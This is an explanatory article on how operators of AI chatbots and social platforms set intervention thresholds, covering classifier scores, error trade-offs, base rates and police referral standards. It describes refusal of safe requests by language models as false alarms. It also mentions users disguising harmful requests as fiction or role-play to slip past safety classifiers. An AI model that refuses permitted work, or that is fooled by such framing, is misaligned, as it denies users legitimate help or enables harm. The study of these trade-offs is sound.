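# Setting Thresholds in Safety Moderation: False Alarms and Missed Catastrophic Cases

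## What is an intervention threshold, and how can it go wrong?

Companies that run social platforms and AI chatbots (operators) monitor what people write, post and ask for, looking for signs that somebody is about to do or suffer serious harm. The signs are rarely conclusive. A violent sentence can come from a person planning an attack, a novelist, or someone in a foul mood, so operators set an intervention threshold, which is the score or stated standard of evidence at which they intervene. Intervening can mean anything from refusing a request to calling the police. An operator that raises its threshold burdens fewer harmless people but misses more dangerous cases.

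### From a message to an action

Imagine that a user sends a chatbot the message "Tomorrow they'll all be sorry they laughed at me." The message usually goes first to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort content into categories. The classifier returns a score, which rises as the content looks more like a given category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's free classifier, lists thirteen categories, including violence, threatening harassment and intent to self-harm. Each category gets its own score between 0 and 1. Suppose the message scores 0.62 for threatening harassment.

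Someone has to choose the score above which the system reacts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for beginners in machine learning, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Similarly, the system flags the chatbot message at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through unreviewed at 0.75. Moderation API's *Flagging thresholds*, a vendor's product manual, gives 0.5 as the default and 0.75 as an example for customers who want to be more lenient, and customers can set a separate threshold for each label. Google warns against choosing 0.5 out of habit, because it is a bad choice when one kind of error is worse than the other or when the thing sought is rare, and both conditions apply to planned violence.

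Developers can also use the classifier's own verdict, since OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag along with each score. The sample code for chatbot developers in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* makes the bot refuse whatever OpenAI's classifier has flagged, then compares the violence score with a cut-off of 0.5 that the developer can change. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the flags but gives no cut-off for them. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and tells developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibrating, so a score of 0.62 may not mean the same thing in the next version.

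Choosing an action is a separate step after flagging. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI likewise tells developers to treat scores as signals and not as automatic decisions to block.

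OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for the company's own chatbot, ChatGPT. Besides classifiers, its detectors include tools that compare files with fingerprints of known material and tools that check words against blocklists. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation along with its context and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user, or escalate to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. A few cases end with a referral, a report that the operator makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative. If a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent. The French news report *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* describes milder measures that OpenAI has since announced.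 ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that fixates on violence, and users whose conversations are repeatedly ended can be temporarily suspended.

The message about people being sorry would therefore be checked against more than one threshold. Only the first would be a decimal, but a reviewer who marks the message "low risk" is also scoring it.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of harmful cases before anyone looks at the evidence, which here is 2%. At the chosen threshold, the operator intervenes on 64 messages, of which 15 are harmful. The other 49 interventions are false alarms. The operator misses 5 harmful messages and correctly leaves 931 harmless ones alone.

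| | Harmful (20) | Harmless (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes (64) | 15 caught | 49 false positives |
| Operator does not intervene (936) | 5 misses | 931 rightly left alone |

A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless case on which the operator intervenes. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case on which it doesn't. Three ratios describe how the system is doing:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
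- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 15 out of 64, or about 23%.

People often confuse the last two. The system in the table flags only 5% of harmless messages, yet 77% of its alarms are false. The gap comes from the low base rate, as Bayes' rule shows. When a company claims "5% false positives", it is worth asking whether it means 5% of harmless messages or 5% of alarms.

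Accuracy is a misleading measure when harmful messages are rare, even though it sounds like the most natural one. Google's *Classification* defines it as the proportion of all classifications that were correct, which in the table is 15 plus 931 out of 1,000, or 94.6%. If the system were switched off, it would flag nothing, so it would get all 980 harmless messages right and all 20 harmful ones wrong. Its accuracy would rise to 98%, even though it would no longer catch the three-quarters of harmful messages it catches now. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, flagging nothing would be 99.99% accurate. The textbook chapter *From Probabilities to Classification* gives this imbalance between the common class and the rare one as the reason not to judge a classifier by accuracy alone.

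As Google points out, all of these figures are measured at one fixed threshold and change when it moves. A vendor who advertises 75% recall without giving the precision or false-positive rate at the same threshold tells buyers very little, since anyone can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. Some measures try to avoid this problem by averaging over every possible threshold. OpenAI reports one such measure for its classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect score. On text, the classifier scored 0.875 for violence but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the measure also depends on how common each category was in the test data. Still, a developer who sets one threshold for every category should not expect the same errors in each.

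Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone can fill in the whole table. OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many of them led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. The disclosure gives the total for the row in which the operator intervenes, but not the number in any of the four cells.

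### How likely, how grave, how drastic

A score estimates only how likely content is to fit a category. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged. The flag is correct, because the category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and the frame very probably does. But nobody is in danger, and an operator would be wrong to read 0.86 as the probability that somebody will get hurt.

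Gravity, unlike likelihood, is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A queue sorted by likelihood ranks a post that is 95% likely to be a cruel insult above a conversation with a 2% chance of preceding a school shooting. Most people would want reviewers to open the conversation first.

Operators do try to take gravity into account, though their definitions can confuse it with likelihood. Meta says it decides what human reviewers see first by severity, virality (how fast people are sharing the content) and the likelihood that the content breaks the rules. But it explains severity with the question "How likely is it that the content could lead to harm", which is about the likelihood of harm, not its gravity. The same page also mentions content with the greatest potential for harm, so Meta presumably has gravity in mind too. Still, the definition leaves unclear whether a near-certain small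 harm or an improbable massacre would be reviewed first.

The threshold also depends on how drastic the operator's intervention is. A refusal deprives the user of an answer, but a ban can take away their livelihood, and a police visit can do much more harm. One operator can therefore set very different thresholds for different interventions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers "even when there's no sign of violent intent". OpenAI requires roughly no evidence of intent for this mild intervention, but much more before calling the police.

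### Thresholds made of words

OpenAI's threshold for referring a case to the police, in the wording it published in April 2026, is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The phrase contains no number, but it is a threshold because it separates the cases that go to the police from those that don't. "Credible" sets a likelihood and "imminent" a time limit, so a believable threat about next year may not meet it. "Harm" sets the severity, rather loosely, and "to others" excludes people who are a danger only to themselves.

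Whether a company intervenes can depend on such phrases. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, OpenAI did not alert the police to the account of the person who later killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because it judged that the account showed no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

Small changes in wording can change which cases meet a threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* compares two texts by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to law enforcement when reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". Its report on government requests uses "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person" for emergency disclosures. A plan to burn down an empty warehouse could meet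 the first standard but would probably fail the second. The texts serve different purposes, so they may not be inconsistent, and the privacy policy permits disclosure without committing Anthropic to it. OpenAI also has a second standard, in its policy for officials who ask for user data. OpenAI (2026) will disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

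Unlike a cut-off of 0.5, a verbal standard can be applied by a reviewer to things no classifier has scored. OpenAI relies on this advantage when it keeps its referral criteria flexible, so that it can find a risk imminent and credible even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means and a time. But the wording does not specify how likely the harm must be. One reviewer may take "credible" to mean more likely than not, while another takes it to mean one chance in ten. The threshold can also shift with new training or a new manager while the published wording stays the same.

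### Who bears the errors

Meta illustrates both errors with a misleading post about public health. A screenshot of the post repeats the falsehood and adds only a menu bar at the top, but a system that isn't aggressive enough fails to recognise it. Changing two words in the image makes it accurate, but a system that is too aggressive still removes it, along with millions of other harmless posts.

False alarms do much more harm to the people accused when the accusation is graver. In the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, describes how Instagram banned him in May 2025 under its rules on child sexual exploitation. He appealed for a month. As the BBC understands it, a human moderator then reviewed the case and upheld the mistaken ban. Instagram restored the account and apologised at the end of July, but banned him again within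 days. He said he felt isolated and feared that the police would knock on his door. More than 500 people have contacted the BBC about bans they call mistaken, including some whose businesses depended on their accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one.

In November 2026, a man in Namyangju, near Seoul, apparently annoyed by Claude's answers, typed a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed the message to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. On 2 December, officers went to his home to look for explosives, with a tactical unit sent in case of an emergency. They found nothing and closed the case, according to The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*.

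Whether an alarm was false depends on what the operator was trying to detect. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026), the police saw no danger but were still considering whether the message itself could be a crime. If "harmful" means a person who is going to plant a bomb, the alarm was false, but if it means a person who makes a criminal threat, the alarm may have been correct. An operator has to choose a definition before it can count its errors, and two operators with different definitions will report different error rates for identical decisions.

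A miss harms other people, such as pupils and teachers at a school or a former girlfriend named in the chat, and in the gravest cases they have no way to complain. A miss that leads to deaths or other grave and irreversible harm is a catastrophic miss, and Tumbler Ridge is the example that critics of OpenAI cite most readily. OpenAI's staff had argued over both kinds of error before that attack. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user months before*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes investigators pushing for far more referrals, while the company worried about the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families. A user whom OpenAI bans can appeal, but the target of an unreported threat usually doesn't know there was a decision to appeal.

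Arguments about where to set a threshold are also confused by ambiguous words. When Engadget calls OpenAI's new limits for teenagers "tighter restrictions", "tighter" means acting on weaker evidence. But a lawyer who wants to "tighten" the standard for calling the police usually means that the company should demand stronger evidence first. "Strict" is ambiguous in the same way. "Lower" and "raise" are clearer. An operator who lowers a threshold intervenes on weaker evidence, and so more often, while one who raises it waits for stronger evidence and intervenes less.

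## Why can no single threshold remove both kinds of error?

A threshold separates harmful cases from harmless ones perfectly only if every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one. In practice, some harmless cases look alarming and some harmful ones look bland, so the scores overlap. An operator who sets the threshold anywhere in that overlap will flag some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

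Signal detection theory, the mathematics of this trade-off, came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s (Acoustics Today, 2021). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who must decide whether a fluctuating voltage is pure noise or noise plus a signal. The psychologists David Green and John Swets extended the theory to human perception and set it out in a 1966 textbook. Landy, in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what might be footsteps. The sound, a faint outline and a trace of perfume add up to a single number for the strength of the evidence. That number tends to be higher when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, just as a moderation score tends to be higher for harmful content but varies from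 case to case.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful cases follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of 2. Real classifiers usually give scores between 0 and 1, but stretching the scale doesn't change which cases are above the threshold.

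The false-positive rate is the part of the harmless curve above the threshold, and the miss rate is the part of the harmful curve below it. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then for a threshold t:

- false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- miss rate = Φ(t − 2)

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate, means 2 apart | Miss rate, means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
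| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

With the means 2 apart, a threshold of 1 flags 15.9% of harmless cases and misses 15.9% of harmful ones. An operator who can't accept that many false alarms might raise the threshold to 2, which cuts the false-positive rate to 2.3% but misses half of the harmful cases. Lowering the threshold to 0 cuts the miss rate to 2.3% but flags half of the harmless cases. No threshold in between brings both error rates to zero, because bell curves never quite reach zero.

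### Moving along a curve and getting a better one

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. With the means 2 apart, recall is 50% at a false-positive rate of 2.3% and 84.1% at a rate of 15.9%. An operator who changes only the threshold moves along this curve, so any gain in recall also raises the false-positive rate.

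A better detector has a different curve. In the table's last column, the means are 4 apart. At a threshold of 3, the detector still flags only 0.13% of harmless cases, but the miss rate falls from 84.1% to 15.9%. The usual measure of this difference is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Another is the area under the ROC curve, which Landy shows is equal to the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is about 92% when d′ is 2 and 99.8% when d′ is 4.

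A company that announces that its system now catches more dangerous conversations may therefore have built a better detector or merely lowered its threshold.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the two effects separately in 13 language models. They sent the models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. All 13 models were more prone to refuse when the system prompt told them to refuse harmful requests than when it told them to answer directly. But the prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models told safe requests from unsafe ones, which depended mostly on the model.

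If a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of the averages in the study, moved from the average readiness under "answer" prompts to the average under "refuse" prompts, it would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and about 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. The finding is much less certain for the three most advanced models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested those models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

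Comparing two detectors at a single threshold each can also mislead, by making the better detector look as flawed as the worse one. In the tests for *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of benign content but missed 54% of harmful content. If their scores followed bell curves like those above, d′ would be about 0.4 for Llama and 1.2 for OLMo. With its threshold set so that it also flagged 85% of benign content, OLMo would then miss only about 1% of harmful content. This is a rough calculation, since the published rates are averages over several test sets, but it suggests that OLMo is the better detector and that its threshold is unsuitable for anyone worried about misses.

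### The most that the evidence allows

There is a limit to how good an ROC curve can get with given evidence. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), proved which test gives the highest recall for any false-positive rate that an investigator will accept. Their result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how common some evidence is among harmful cases divided by how common it is among harmless ones. An operator should flag a case with evidence x when

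p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless) > k

and should set k so that the false-positive rate comes out at the permitted level.

To see why this works, suppose that every conversation falls into exactly one of these four groups:

| What the conversation contains | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named target and a date | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| A question about getting a weapon | 20% | 4% | 5 |
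| A long description of violence | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| None of these | 25% | 85% | 0.3 |

If an operator is willing to flag 5% of harmless cases, it can flag both the conversations with a named target and the weapon questions. The conversations with a named target include 1% of harmless cases and 30% of harmful ones. The weapon questions add another 4% of harmless cases and 20% of harmful ones, so recall is 50%.

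Now suppose the operator ignores the weapon questions and uses those 4 points to flag descriptions of violence instead. That is enough to flag only two-fifths of them, which catches 10% of harmful cases instead of 20%, so recall falls to 40%. Every other swap also lowers recall, because the operator gives up evidence with a higher ratio for evidence with a lower one. Neyman and Pearson's proof follows the same reasoning. They compare the likelihood-ratio test with another test that has the same false-positive rate, set aside the cases that both flag, and show that the likelihood-ratio test catches at least as many of the remaining harmful cases.

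In the bell-curve example, the likelihood ratio is 1 at a score of 1, about 7 at a score of 2 and about 55 at a score of 3. Because the ratio keeps rising with the score, a single threshold on the score is the best test. But Landy shows that if one class's scores are much more spread out than the other's, a very low score can point to that class as strongly as a very high one, so the best rule needs two cut-offs. An operator with such a detector could improve its results by first converting the scores into likelihood ratios.

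But once an operator ranks cases by their true likelihood ratios, processing the same evidence differently can't improve the curve. The operator needs new information, such as the user's earlier conversations or the answer to a follow-up question.

The lemma also assumes that the investigator knows exactly how the evidence is distributed among harmless and harmful cases. Operators have to estimate this from past cases, which include few attacks. Neyman and Pearson noted that the best test against one alternative may not be the best against another. The best detector for finding people who plan school shootings may therefore be worse at finding stalkers than another detector with the same false-positive rate.

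### Why the scores overlap

The most obvious cause is that people with very different purposes use the same words. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can hide harmful requests in fiction, role-play or educational framing, while innocent requests can contain alarming words.

Harmless texts are most likely to be flagged by mistake when they closely resemble harmful ones. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages, included harmless texts made by rewriting harmful ones to remove the harm but keep most of the words. These rewritten texts made up 171 of the 1,153 harmless texts but 10 of the 18 false positives.

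Some users create the overlap on purpose. Ferrao and colleagues looked for prompts that a set of classifiers could not clearly label, with an estimated probability of harm between 35% and 65%. About 70% of these prompts were already labelled in an existing dataset as adversarial, meaning written to get around a safety system. When an operator learns to recognise one disguise, such users have a reason to try another.

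Flaws in the detector cause part of the overlap. The error analysis in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes inoffensive texts with positive or event-related wording that one or more models flagged as unsafe. It also found that models sometimes apply broad ideas of safety instead of the criterion in their instructions. Better training could remove errors like these, because the text and instructions already contain the information needed to avoid them.

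A harder problem is that the writer may not have decided anything yet. Two employees might each tell a chatbot on Monday that they could kill their boss. One forgets about it by the evening, while the other loses his job on Friday and starts looking for a gun. On Monday there may have been no difference between them, in their messages or in their minds, in which case a reviewer could not have known that day which of them would become dangerous, because that depended on events that hadn't happened yet.

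Reviewers disagree even when they only have to decide whether a text is harmful. Ferrao and colleagues had people label 1,275 of their difficult prompts. On prompts labelled by more than one person, agreement on safe versus harmful was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched those in the original dataset for only 72% of prompts. These prompts were chosen for being hard, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

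Language models that label data disagree with each other too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the examples in BeaverTails, a dataset for training and testing safety systems. According to the paper, human labellers would probably disagree more, and a new team of people could change an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels.

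Annotators may have different thresholds. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the boundary between "hateful" and "merely offensive", for which annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decision. Of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These pairs seem to have seen the same evidence and drawn the line in different places, although they may also have understood the words differently. None of three ways of training a model on these labels made it accurate on the boundary posts.

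*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which deals with the severity of cyberbullying, argues that the majority label isn't a valid reference point when annotators disagree. Taking that label as the truth is a common remedy and produces a definite error rate, but the annotators still disagree about which decisions are errors. If three reviewers call a post harmful and two call it harmless, no threshold can satisfy all five, because the first three will see an error if the detector leaves the post alone and the other two will see one if it flags the post.

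### Could a good enough model separate the cases?

One might object that the overlap only reflects the limits of today's detectors. A model that understood context, irony and character much better than any human reader could separate the two curves enough for a threshold to fit between them.

Both kinds of error can be removed in some tasks. Neyman and Pearson wrote that the two errors "can rarely be eliminated completely", but they gave an exception. If the question is whether a bag contains a black ball, drawing one proves that it does. Matching an uploaded file against the fingerprint of a known illegal image comes close to this, because the check is for something already in the file. Scores can also perfectly separate harmful from harmless messages in a particular test, as they did for English messages about gambling harm in Tuzhykov's synthetic data, although the service's recommended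 actions still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

Detectors can also improve a lot before they reach the lemma's limit. Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers to infer the user's intent before deciding whether a prompt was harmful. The version they rewarded for describing that intent faithfully had the best average performance on five outside benchmarks. The overlap for planned violence may likewise become much smaller than it is today, and an operator whose detector has a d′ of 4 faces a far easier choice than one whose detector has a d′ of 2.

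Even a model that read every record perfectly could not perfectly predict future acts, because people with identical records can act differently. Suppose 1,000 users have records that look identical to the operator, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. A model that scores consistently must give all 1,000 the same score. If that score is above the threshold, the operator intervenes on 990 harmless people, and if it is below, the operator misses ten attackers. One of these errors is unavoidable even if the model correctly puts each user's risk at 1%.

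The operator could split the group by learning who has bought a weapon, visited the target, or written something similar on another service, but collecting this information would mean watching the other 990 people more closely too. To remove both kinds of error, the operator would have to keep splitting until every group contained only future attackers or only people who will never attack.

Even a complete record of people's lives so far might not be enough to predict what they will do if they haven't made up their minds. Their choice may depend on a quarrel next week, whether a friend calls, or how the chatbot replies. A model could separate those who will act from those who won't without error only if it could also predict those events and how each person would respond.

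An operator could avoid the problem by looking only for messages that contain a threat, instead of trying to predict attacks. A very good model might then make errors only where reviewers disagree about what a threat is. But someone who planned an attack without threatening anyone would no longer count as a miss.

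## Why are most alarms about rare harms false, and missed cases hard to count?

When harmless people vastly outnumber harmful ones, a detector can clear nearly every harmless person and still be wrong in nearly every alarm, because even a tiny error rate among the harmless produces far more false alarms than there are real cases.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

Bayes' rule gives precision from the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. The share of all cases that are harmful and flagged is the base rate times recall. The share that are harmless but flagged anyway is one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. Precision is the harmful flags divided by all flags:

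precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For the 1,000 messages in the earlier example, that is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.049), or 23%.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and the operator's detector has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This would be an excellent detector, with a d′ of about 4.7 if its scores followed bell curves.

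| | Planning an attack (100) | Not planning one (999,999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct, even though a flag is strong evidence. A flag raises the chance that a given user is planning an attack by a factor of about 950, which is its likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-positive rate, or 0.95 / 0.001). But that chance was only one in 10 million before the flag, so it is still very small afterward.

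Better recall would hardly help. Even if a detector caught all 100 planners, only one in 10,000 flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would help far more, raising precision to about one in 1,050. For half of the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10.5 million.

The operator could also raise the threshold until half of the flags were right, but on the bell-curve model it would then flag only about 24 of the 100 planners, along with about 24 harmless people. That estimate is uncertain, because nobody knows whether real scores follow a bell curve so far from the average. If the operator keeps the lower threshold, somebody has to review a million people. At ten minutes each, that is more than 80 years of full-time work for one reviewer, unless further stages of checking reduce the number first.

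It also matters whether the operator counts users or messages. The 0.1% in this example is a rate per user. If the detector instead scored each message separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, a harmless person who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a crime writer will set off the same alarm repeatedly while most people never do, but the rate per person can still be much higher than the rate per message.

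### Spies and intruders

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for employee screening. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while somebody answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research gave reason to expect. It then compared two thresholds:

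| | Spies who fail the test (of 10) | Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High threshold | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The council called this an unacceptable choice for screening staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It advised that agencies using the polygraph treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

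When the police use the same test on suspects, a failed result is much more likely to be correct. If half of the people tested are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council summarised the difference with a false positive index, which is the number of false positives for each deceptive person the test correctly identifies. The index is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is a serious security risk than when one in two is. The base rate affected the index more than the threshold or the test's accuracy did, across the values the council compared.

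Operators have reason to treat flags differently depending on what they already know about a user. If a classmate has reported a user for talking about an attack, a flag on that user is much more likely to be right than an identical flag on someone picked out of a billion users.

The council thought that screening might deter people who believe in the test from breaking the rules, even if it catches hardly anyone. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Someone planning an attack who knows that the operator is looking for such plans may give up the plan, or may just stop typing about it, which would make them harder to find.

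False alarms can also cause misses. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, for a total of about 20. Even if a detector caught all of these records, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would add about ten false alarms, so only about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it caught 70% of them, the same false-positive rate would make about 58% of its alarms right.

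Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events a day and considered a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. The security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Based on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories, he thought most operators would lose all faith in a device well before half its alarms were false, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security. Moderators who review flags for a living may be more patient. If they aren't, they may dismiss some correct alarms, and a system whose detector has 95% recall could then catch far fewer than 95% of cases.

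### Predicting suicide

Researchers have tested predictions of rare harm most thoroughly in medicine, where hospital and death records show what happened to patients afterwards. Belsher and colleagues, in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), reviewed 17 studies that followed more than 14 million people and covered 64 models. Most models had good overall classification accuracy (0.80 or higher), but precision in predicting deaths by suicide was 1% or lower in most models.

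Newer methods have not removed the problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. Recall was between 45% and 82%, and the false-positive rate was between 5% and 9%. They then asked what a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, would achieve in different populations:

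| Population and outcome | Base rate over one year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The way a study recruits patients can hide this effect. Many researchers use a case-control design, comparing people who harmed themselves with a similar number who didn't. Half of the sample may then be positive, far more than in any real clinic, which raises precision. Two of the studies in the review had almost identical likelihood ratios, 6.3 and 6.2. Precision was 61% in the case-control study, where 20% of patients had harmed themselves, and 4% in the study that followed ordinary mental health outpatients, where 0.7% had. A company that tests a moderation classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages inflates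 the classifier's measured precision in the same way.

Spittal and colleagues concluded that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients get treatment. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, were more hopeful. They found 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested on new groups of patients, and judged nearly all the studies at high risk of bias. But five models performed well on new patients. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because they emphasise different measures. Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked mainly at how well a model ranks patients by risk and whether its stated probabilities are correct. A model can rank people well and still have low precision when the outcome is rare.

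Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports an economic study of American primary care, in which flagged patients would get a safety plan and a telephone call. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this was worth the cost if at least 0.07% of flagged patients (about one in 1,400) would otherwise die by suicide. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which uses more resources, the minimum was 0.2%. An operator could hardly use the same reasoning to justify sending police to 1,400 people because one of them would otherwise die by suicide.

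Some people who are wrongly flagged may also need help. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most of the patients its model wrongly flagged had many strong risk factors, and recommended outreach to them too. A person can be in serious distress without attempting suicide within the year, and a friendly call can still help them. This argument is much weaker for a ban or a police report, which offers the person no help.

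### How common are the signs?

Operators need a base rate to use this arithmetic, but few publish one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the first figure by roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people.

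At that base rate, false alarms are a much smaller problem. The detector from the billion-user example had 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. If it looked for these conversations with the same error rates, about 59% of its flags would be correct, because the conversations are about 15,000 times more common than the attack planners were. It also has to find only conversations with signs of suicidal planning, rather than predict who will attempt suicide. Predicting deaths would involve a far lower base rate and far lower precision.

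OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. Suppose a detector with 80% recall flags 0.15% of users. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless users, the true share is about 0.125%, or a million people out of 800 million. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the true share is about 0.06%, or half a million. Wrongly flagging one more harmless user in every 2,000 therefore halves the estimate. OpenAI did not publish the error rates of the tools behind its figures, so outsiders can't check how much these errors affect them. It acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

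### Why misses are harder to count

An operator can measure its precision by reviewing what it flagged, but to measure its recall it also has to find the harmful cases it didn't flag. In the billion-user example, that means finding five people among 999 million whose conversations nobody has read.

The share of unflagged users who are harmless doesn't show whether the detector works because, like accuracy, it would be 99.99999% in this example even with the detector switched off.

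Successful interventions also make counting harder. Suppose the police visit a man whom an operator has reported, and he never attacks anyone. The visit may have stopped him, or he may never have been going to attack, and his later behaviour looks the same either way. If the operator counts every flagged person who didn't attack as a false alarm, it will count any attacks it prevented as errors and underestimate its precision.

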